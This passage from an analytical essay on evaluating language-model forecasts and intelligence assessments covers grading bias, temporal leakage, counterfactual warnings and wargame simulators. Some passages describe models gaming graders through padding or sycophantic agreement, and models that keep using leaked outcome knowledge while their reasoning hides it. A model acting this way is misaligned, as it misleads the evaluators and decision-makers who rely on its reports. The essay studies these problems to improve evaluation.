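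Tetlock co-wrote this study and both critiques, and the researchers devised the markers themselves, so an independent replication would be valuable. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, but this can't explain its results in the newer experiment, whose questions resolved after that data ended. Human forecasters wrote all the explanations, and the link between grades and accuracy may be weaker or stronger for text that a model writes.

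### Long, fluent and agreeable text

Length was among the strongest influences on the tournament ratings. The square root of an explanation's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its average rating and −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. Longer explanations take people more time to write, but a language model can double the length of a report in seconds.

*MA-Bench* shows a similar effect with a judge model instead of human raters. The rank correlation between the length of a model's briefs and its score was 0.70 without a word limit and 0.26 with a limit of 3,000 words. The second figure is partly due to the researchers measuring length before they cut off the excess. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, wrote about 5,200 words per brief, lost everything after the first 3,000, and came fourteenth of twenty.

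Removing the word limit raised the average score by about 0.10. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.485 to 0.562, with briefs three times as long. *MA-Bench* attributes such gains to additional relevant content, which is plausible, since the judge has to match each requirement to something in the brief. But the rubric does not penalize padding. Even with a perfectly fair judge, a model that covers every possibility will meet more requirements than one that selects the important ones, yet a commander with ten minutes may be better served by the more selective brief. The word limit is therefore a sensible part of the test. Removing it changed the ranking only slightly overall, although Claude Opus 5 moved from third to first.

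Fluency is harder to control than length. The Melbourne researchers asked 14 raters how useful the official scale was for separating the quality of reasoning from the quality of writing. Eight called it fairly useful, four somewhat useful and two only slightly useful. Clear prose may be a sign of care in a student's essay, but not in a language model's report.

A model could also earn higher grades by agreeing with the grader. Tetlock and Mellers feared this kind of favouritism in managers, and a sycophantic model would exploit it even if nobody intended it to. To measure the effects of length and style, an evaluator can give graders two versions of an assessment with the same evidence and probability, one of them padded to twice the length or rewritten in smoother prose. To measure the effect of agreement, the evaluator can ask graders to record their own view privately, then give half of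 them an argument that supports it and the other half an equally well-sourced argument against it. Any difference in the grades shows how much a model could gain without improving its analysis.

### Two tests of cyber threat intelligence

In cyber threat intelligence, the study of who attacks computer networks and how, two ways of scoring can give very different results. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts two tests. In one of them, CyberMetric, 25 models and 30 human experts answered multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o got 91.25% right, while the experts averaged 72.24%.

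The other test, CyberThreat-Eval, followed an analyst's actual work. The models had to sort through incoming public reports, search for context and write a report specific enough to guide the response to an attack. None met the analysts' standard for describing complex attackers or for report quality.

Palmieri and colleagues attribute the models' apparent lead in the first test to the test's design. That conclusion may be too strong, because a model can know more facts than an expert and still be bad at deciding which ones matter. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may write acceptable reports.

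Neither test compares the grade of a report with the truth of its conclusions. Analysts might reject a report that names the right attacker or accept one that names the wrong one. But the contrast does show that a high score on questions with known answers can't replace grading reports. Graders also have little evidence of how much of a polished report a model may have invented. Palmieri and colleagues found that more than twenty of the 74 studies they reviewed name invented content as a concern. Only one measured how often it occurred in a complete system for open-source intelligence, and it reported 4% under favourable conditions.

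### Sealing the grades before the outcome

A fairly simple study could settle whether experts' grades predict the accuracy of language models' assessments. ForecastBench already scores systems such as the one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) against outcomes. The study would add written reasoning and grades:

1. Several models write assessments of questions that will resolve within a year, each with its evidence, alternatives and a probability.
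2. Graders record their own probability for each question, then mark the assessments without knowing which model wrote them.
3. A third party locks away the marks before any question resolves.
4. When the outcomes arrive, the researchers compare each assessment's marks with its accuracy relative to other forecasts on the same question.

Sealing the grades before the outcome is known matters because people who know how events turned out tend to exaggerate how foreseeable they were. A grader who knew that an attack had happened would find a report that predicted it more convincing, and part of the measured link between grades and accuracy would then come from the grader's hindsight.

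The researchers should calculate the correlation between grades and accuracy separately for each model. Stronger models probably both write better reports and forecast better, so pooling all the models could produce a high correlation even if grades were useless for deciding which of one model's reports to believe. The researchers should also check whether grades predict accuracy better than report length alone does. To test for overconfidence, they can compare how often statements given a 90% probability prove true in highly graded and poorly graded reports.

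The size of the study depends on how strong a correlation it needs to detect. About 215 independent assessments would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, as in the newer experiment. Detecting the tournament's 0.07 with the same chance would take about 1,600. Assessments of the same question share an outcome, so the study would need many different questions as well as many reports. Models can write that many reports in a day, but experts would need months to grade them carefully, especially with at least three graders for each.

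Tetlock and Mellers recommend that opponents agree on the terms of such a test in advance. Defenders of the standards would say how weak the link between grades and accuracy would have to be for them to stop treating grades as a sign of accuracy, and critics would say how strong it would have to be to satisfy them. Even a strong link would be shown only for questions whose answers become known. The researchers could learn something about other questions by checking whether the link weakens as the wait for an answer grows. If grades predicted accuracy as well over a year as over a month, it would be more reasonable to rely on them for a five-year assessment, though a question about a dead leader's motives would still be different because its answer may never be known.

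## Whether a missing outcome can be reconstructed

Waiting for the outcome doesn't help to score an assessment if someone acted on it and so changed what happened. If a warning of a raid led a navy to reinforce a port, an evaluator scoring the warning has to work out whether the raiders would have attacked without the reinforcements. People disagree about whether anyone can do this well enough for the result to count as a score.

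Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes, the results that each possible response would have if someone chose it. Y(1) is the outcome if the navy reinforces the port, and Y(0) is the outcome if it doesn't. Each equals 1 if there is an attack and 0 if there isn't. A navy that reinforces sees only Y(1), which makes Y(0) a counterfactual outcome. The effect of reinforcing, Y(1) − Y(0), stays unknown because nobody sees both outcomes for the same port on the same night. The results of plans a staff rejects are missing in the same way.

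### How a sound warning comes to look overconfident

Suppose an analyst issues fifty warnings, each correctly giving an 80% chance of attack if nobody responds. If nobody responds, forty attacks come, and her Brier score is (40 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.8²) ÷ 50 = 0.16. If the navy acts on every warning and prevents thirty of the attacks, only ten come, and her score is (10 × 0.2² + 40 × 0.8²) ÷ 50 = 0.52. Answering 50% every time would have earned a better score, 0.25. She looks badly overconfident, because events she called 80% likely happened 20% of the time, but only because the evaluator compared her estimate of Y(0), the outcome without a response, with a record of Y(1), the outcome with one.

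Correcting her would do harm. If her superiors make her say 20% instead, the navy may stay in harbour, in which case forty attacks will come and her score will be 0.52 again. A language model trained on such outcomes could likewise learn to understate the threats that its users usually stop.

The record doesn't show that she was right either. If reinforcing a port never provokes an attack, the ten attacks would have happened anyway, and the navy may have prevented anywhere from none to all of the other forty. So between 20% and 100% of the warnings would have come true without a response. That range includes gross overconfidence, perfect calibration and underconfidence, and another thousand warnings won't narrow it if the navy acts on all of them.

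Tetlock and Mellers give the 9/11 attacks as an example of a self-negating prediction. They argue that the attacks would not have occurred if an agency had had information precise enough to act on. They also describe how blame distorts later warnings. When critics punish an agency for a false alarm, it raises its threshold for warning and misses an attack, and critics then punish it for the miss. The agency alternates between the two errors without getting better at telling real threats from empty ones. An evaluator who counted thirty prevented attacks as false alarms could start that cycle.

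Davis (2003) argues in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, that the goal of warning is to limit damage, not to maximise predictive accuracy. One of his examples of successful warning comes from the early 1990s, when the United States defused preparations for war between India and Pakistan. An evaluator who recorded only whether war broke out would count that warning as a mistake.

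Governments face the same difficulty when they claim that deterrence worked. The threat may have stopped the adversary, or the adversary may never have intended to attack, lacked the means or resolve, or held back for an unrelated reason. In *Dancing in the Dark*, Sweijs and Bertolini (2023) advise analysts to establish that the adversary had motive, means and opportunity, and then to argue what would have happened without the deterrent, using only plausible changes to history. They also warn that an opponent may see a defensive measure as aggressive and respond to it. If reinforcing a port can provoke an attack, even the example's lower limit of 20% no longer holds.

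### Replaying cases whose ending is known

An evaluator can test a model on past cases by giving it only the material available on a certain date, asking for a forecast and scoring it immediately. A forecast made today about 2023 can't have changed what happened in 2023, so the model's warning can't prevent the event it predicts. However, warnings that other people gave at the time could still have affected the outcome. In a replay of the India–Pakistan crisis, a model that predicted war would lose points even if war would have followed without the American intervention.

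A bigger problem, called temporal leakage, is that the model may have read about the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of questions alone can also give answers away. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 asks a model a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question has already resolved can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another had resolved early or were trivial for similar reasons. Questions written afterwards from news reports are also flawed, because news seldom covers what didn't happen. On one such set, even weak classifiers got over 80% right.

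Search tools can also reveal the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used about 390 resolved questions to test the date filters that many replays rely on. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the chosen date, and for 41% it returned a page that gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One search about North Korean missile tests returned a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another, about a possible war between the United States and Iran, returned a timeline running to 2025 that listed no war.

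El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which the search had returned the answer. Its Brier score was about 0.11 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer, and 0.24 with clean pages, which was about the same as with no pages. The researchers chose these questions because their search results leaked the answer, so the gap shows how much a leak can distort a score, not the average distortion across a test. About 46% of the Google pages for 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025, which is a reason to replay recent events.

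Turning off the search tool doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some of which had resolved before the models' training ended and some after. The models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 removed 48% of that advantage. The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed only a third, probably because the press covers those events so heavily.

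Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem, so an expert grading their explanations would have missed it. Models trained to reason at length included no later facts in 98.8% of their explanations, yet they had a larger remaining advantage than the other models.

However, the 52% may overstate leakage. A model's training data legitimately contains more information about the months before training ended than about the months after, so the model should forecast the earlier period better even if that data includes none of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage. When they tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after training, where leakage was impossible, four still did significantly better on the older questions. Li and colleagues compared two models on the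 same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap between them. But the model that did better had also trained on more recent material, so part of its lead may be legitimate.

To measure leakage itself, Zhang and Stadie planted some. They trained two copies of an open model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. Reading one such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and reading 64 improved it by 0.063. They also give a formula for the improvement on a single question:

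improvement = b × w × (2 − w)

where b is the squared error of an honest forecast and w is how far the leaked knowledge pulls the forecast towards the truth, from 0 to 1. Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, so b is 0.36. A vague memory that pulls the forecast halfway, to 70%, improves the score by 0.36 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.27, which is three quarters of what perfect recall would give.

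The improvement was 0.128 on the fifth of questions where the honest copy did worst and 0.010 on the fifth where it did best. Intelligence services would most like to replay surprises, such as a sudden invasion, where even slight recall of the outcome helps most. Leakage can also hide overconfidence, because recalling the outcome can make a model's confident forecasts correct.

Leakage doesn't invalidate every replay. Using suitable comparison models or a known training date, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among newer models. GPT-5.5's score jumped by 0.078 at the date its training ended. Five other models showed no significant leakage, though the tests could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

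Others try to prevent leakage. *TEMPO* (2026) trains a model to reason only from evidence that predates a given day. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a forecast's rationale into claims, dates each one, and keeps only those that pass the date check. Both approaches control which evidence the model uses, but a model trained on the outcome could still select the earlier evidence that happened to point to it. The safest replays use events from after the model's training ended, with a margin of a few months because published training dates are unreliable. An intelligence service could also use cases from its own files that never became public.

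### Running plans in a simulator

Unlike a replay, a simulator can run the rejected plans as well as the chosen one, but the results depend on the simulator's rules and on how the simulated enemy behaves.

In an early example, Goecks and Waytowich (2024, *COA-GPT*) had GPT-4 Turbo write plans for a task force to cross a river and seize an objective, and ran the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Human feedback improved the plans, and the best version's average score was 3.4% below a human expert's.

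That small gap depends on the scoring. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, but under the scoring rules each destroyed enemy unit offset one friendly loss. A commander who gave more weight to friendly losses might have ranked the methods differently. *WARBENCH* warns that planners optimised for enemy casualties or captured territory may repeat the errors of attrition warfare. The simulated enemy's ground forces also moved to fixed defensive positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol, so the test couldn't show how a plan would fare against an opponent who adapted.

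A newer paper, *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), runs plans written by language models against an opponent that predicts where the most important units will go and moves its defences and firepower in response. This opponent raised the average suppression rate by 31.8% compared with a traditional one that follows rules. Huang and colleagues reasonably conclude that their test is stricter, but it isn't necessarily closer to what would happen against a real enemy, who may be slower, cleverer or simply different.

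In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) found that the same plans won less often against a stronger simulated enemy. In 50 invented scenarios, the friendly side won 92% of the time when the enemy used a single randomly generated response, and 82% when it generated eight and used the best. A report could have given either percentage as the plans' success rate. However, the difference was only five scenarios, the plans came from simple random programs rather than a language model, and most of the researchers work for a company in the field.

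The same project found an easily missed error in which a setting meant to change how each scenario was framed had no effect on the plans. A test of whether framing mattered would therefore have found an effect of exactly zero. The researchers noticed the error because they recorded the settings, plans and scores separately. An evaluator who saw only the final score might have reported that framing did not affect the planner.

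Human umpires don't remove such assumptions. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies lessons from wargaming to AI judges, cites the analyst Downes-Martin's argument that adjudicators are "dominant players" rather than impartial controllers. He recommends studying their behaviour as closely as that of the other players. This applies equally to a language model that decides which side wins an exchange.

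An evaluator can partly check a simulator by having it predict the results of plans that commanders carry out. If many of these predictions are badly wrong, the simulator's results for the rejected plans deserve little trust. Good predictions are weaker evidence in its favor, because the rejected plans may depend on parts of the simulator that the chosen ones never used. Running each plan against several kinds of enemy and reporting the full range of results also helps. If the northern route beats the southern one against all of them, that ranking is more believable than any single win rate.

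### Asking conditional questions

Before the commander decides, an evaluator can ask the model how likely an attack is if the navy reinforces the port, and how likely one is if it doesn't. This removes the confusion in the fifty warnings, because each probability is now tied to a specific response. The evaluator scores the answer whose condition comes true and discards the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that models did worse on such questions than on ordinary ones, so a model with a good general record may not do well on them. The cancelled questions also stay unscored. Reciprocal scoring could give them a substitute score, but that score would measure agreement between skilled forecasters, not what the rejected response would have done.

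Even questions that resolve can be misleading, because commanders don't choose at random. Suppose there are 100 ports, and reinforcing one always halves its risk. The commander has good sources and reinforces only the ports in real danger.

| Ports | Risk if left alone | Risk if reinforced | Commander's choice | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in high danger | 80% | 40% | Reinforce | 20 |
| 50 in low danger | 10% | 5% | Leave alone | 5 |

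Of the reinforced ports, 40% are attacked, compared with 10% of the others. A model that can't tell the ports apart could learn this pattern and forecast a 40% chance of attack if the commander reinforces and 10% if he doesn't. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated on the questions that resolved. But a commander who took them as advice would stop reinforcing, and attacks on the high-danger ports would double.

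The model has estimated how often attacks occur at ports that commanders choose to reinforce, but the commander needs to know what reinforcing this port would change. Careful wording can make clear that the question is about the effect of reinforcing, but scoring against resolved outcomes still rewards models for estimating the attack rate at reinforced ports.

Choosing at random which ports to reinforce would solve this. The two groups would face similar dangers, so the difference in attacks would show the effect of reinforcing. It would also test the fifty warnings. Suppose the navy left five of the fifty ports, chosen at random, without reinforcements, and four were attacked. That fits the analyst's 80%, but if the true rate were only 50%, four or more would still be attacked nearly one time in five. To learn much, the navy would have to leave many more ports without reinforcements, which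 no responsible commander would do.

Lotteries are more acceptable where the choice matters little. A staff that thinks two patrol routes are equally good could toss a coin to choose one, then score the model's conditional forecasts for that route. Over a few hundred patrols, this would give a fair measure of how well the model predicts the effects of routine decisions. It would be less useful for judging forecasts about rare and dangerous decisions, because staffs don't make those by lottery.

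### After-action reviews and opened archives

In an after-action review, the people involved reconstruct what happened and why. Years later, archives may also show what the adversary knew and intended. Reconstructing an outcome this way relies on evidence about the actual case, so it doesn't require a simulator or a lottery.

In September 1962 the US agencies judged that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba, and within weeks they knew they had been wrong. According to Davis's account of the Cuban missile crisis, this was partly because the analysts hadn't known how badly misinformed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was about the seriousness of American warnings. An evaluator can use a reconstruction like this to distinguish poor reasoning from missing information, which the outcome alone can't do.

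A review can also show whether the warning or the response failed. Allowing for hindsight bias, Davis concludes from the public record that analysts warned before 9/11 of a rising danger of a major attack, and that officials received and believed the warning but didn't take adequate measures.

Hindsight bias is the main weakness of reviews. Tetlock and Mellers note that after an attack, even the officials who read the intelligence find it hard to recall how likely they had thought an attack was. Partisans make the problem worse by demanding far more proof for conclusions they dislike. Language models have one advantage here, because a log can record the model's estimate and the documents it was given, so no one has to rely on memory for the estimate. At least some reviewers should still judge that log without being told what happened.

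Archives are selective too. Governments release some files and keep or destroy others, and leaders often don't write down their reasons. Reviews also tend to follow disasters, so uneventful cases get less study. Evaluators who used only cases that had already been reviewed would see mostly missed attacks and might conclude that a model warns too rarely. They should choose in advance which cases to review, including some where nothing happened.

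Even a complete archive may not contain the missing outcome. A detailed plan for the raid would show that the adversary was considering one, but armed forces write many plans they never use. An order for the raid, with a note that it was cancelled because of the navy's reinforcements, would be much stronger evidence.

### Which parts of a plan can still be checked

Facts that existed before the commander chose a plan are the same under every plan, so an evaluator can check all the plans against them. The enemy reacts after the choice, and the evaluator can observe that reaction only for the plan the commander carried out.

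| Part of a plan | What it can be checked against | Possible for rejected plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel, range and ammunition | Performance data and stocks | Yes |
| Timing | Distances, speeds and schedules | Yes |
| Clear legal limits | Treaties, rules of engagement, lists of protected sites | Yes |
| Enemy positions at the time of planning | Later imagery or captured records | Yes, if the records turn up |
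| The enemy's reaction | Events after the decision | No |
| Success of the mission | Events after the decision | No |

COA-GPT's instructions to the model make a similar distinction. A plan is feasible if it can accomplish the mission within the available time, space and resources. It must also balance cost and risk against the advantage gained, and differ significantly from the other plans. Much of feasibility can be checked with arithmetic. If an aircraft carries 9 tonnes of fuel, burns 3 tonnes an hour and must land with 2 in reserve, a plan that keeps it airborne for two and a half hours leaves it half a tonne short, which can be established without flying the plan. Huang and colleagues' system includes a program that checks such hard constraints before a plan runs. Whether the risk is worth the advantage depends on the commander's priorities, so no later fact will settle that question.

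Whether a plan is legal can only partly be checked. A plan to bomb a hospital that is treating patients and serves no military purpose breaks the law regardless of the result. Deciding whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm for the advantage expected takes judgment, and lawyers may disagree. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests the legal risk and moral harm of models' decisions in conflicts designed to resemble plausible future ones. Such tests are useful alongside a win rate, because a simulator that awards points for destroyed units may give an unlawful plan a high score.

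Plans that depend on enemy positions need more care to score. Suppose a plan avoids a valley because the model estimates that an air-defence battery is probably there, and later imagery shows that the valley was empty. The detour may still have been sensible, so the evaluator should judge it by what the staff knew at the time. The evaluator should separately score the probability the model gave for the battery, along with its other estimates of enemy positions.

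A warning of a raid usually rests on claims about the present, such as that the raiders have loaded their boats or that their leader has given the order. Reinforcing the port later can't change whether those claims were true when the model made them. The model should therefore give each claim its own probability, and the evaluator should store these with the warning. If captured records later show that the raiders had made no preparations in most of the fifty cases, the 80% forecast was almost certainly too high. If they show orders to attack in forty, the warnings look sound, although a leader can always call off a raid for his own reasons.
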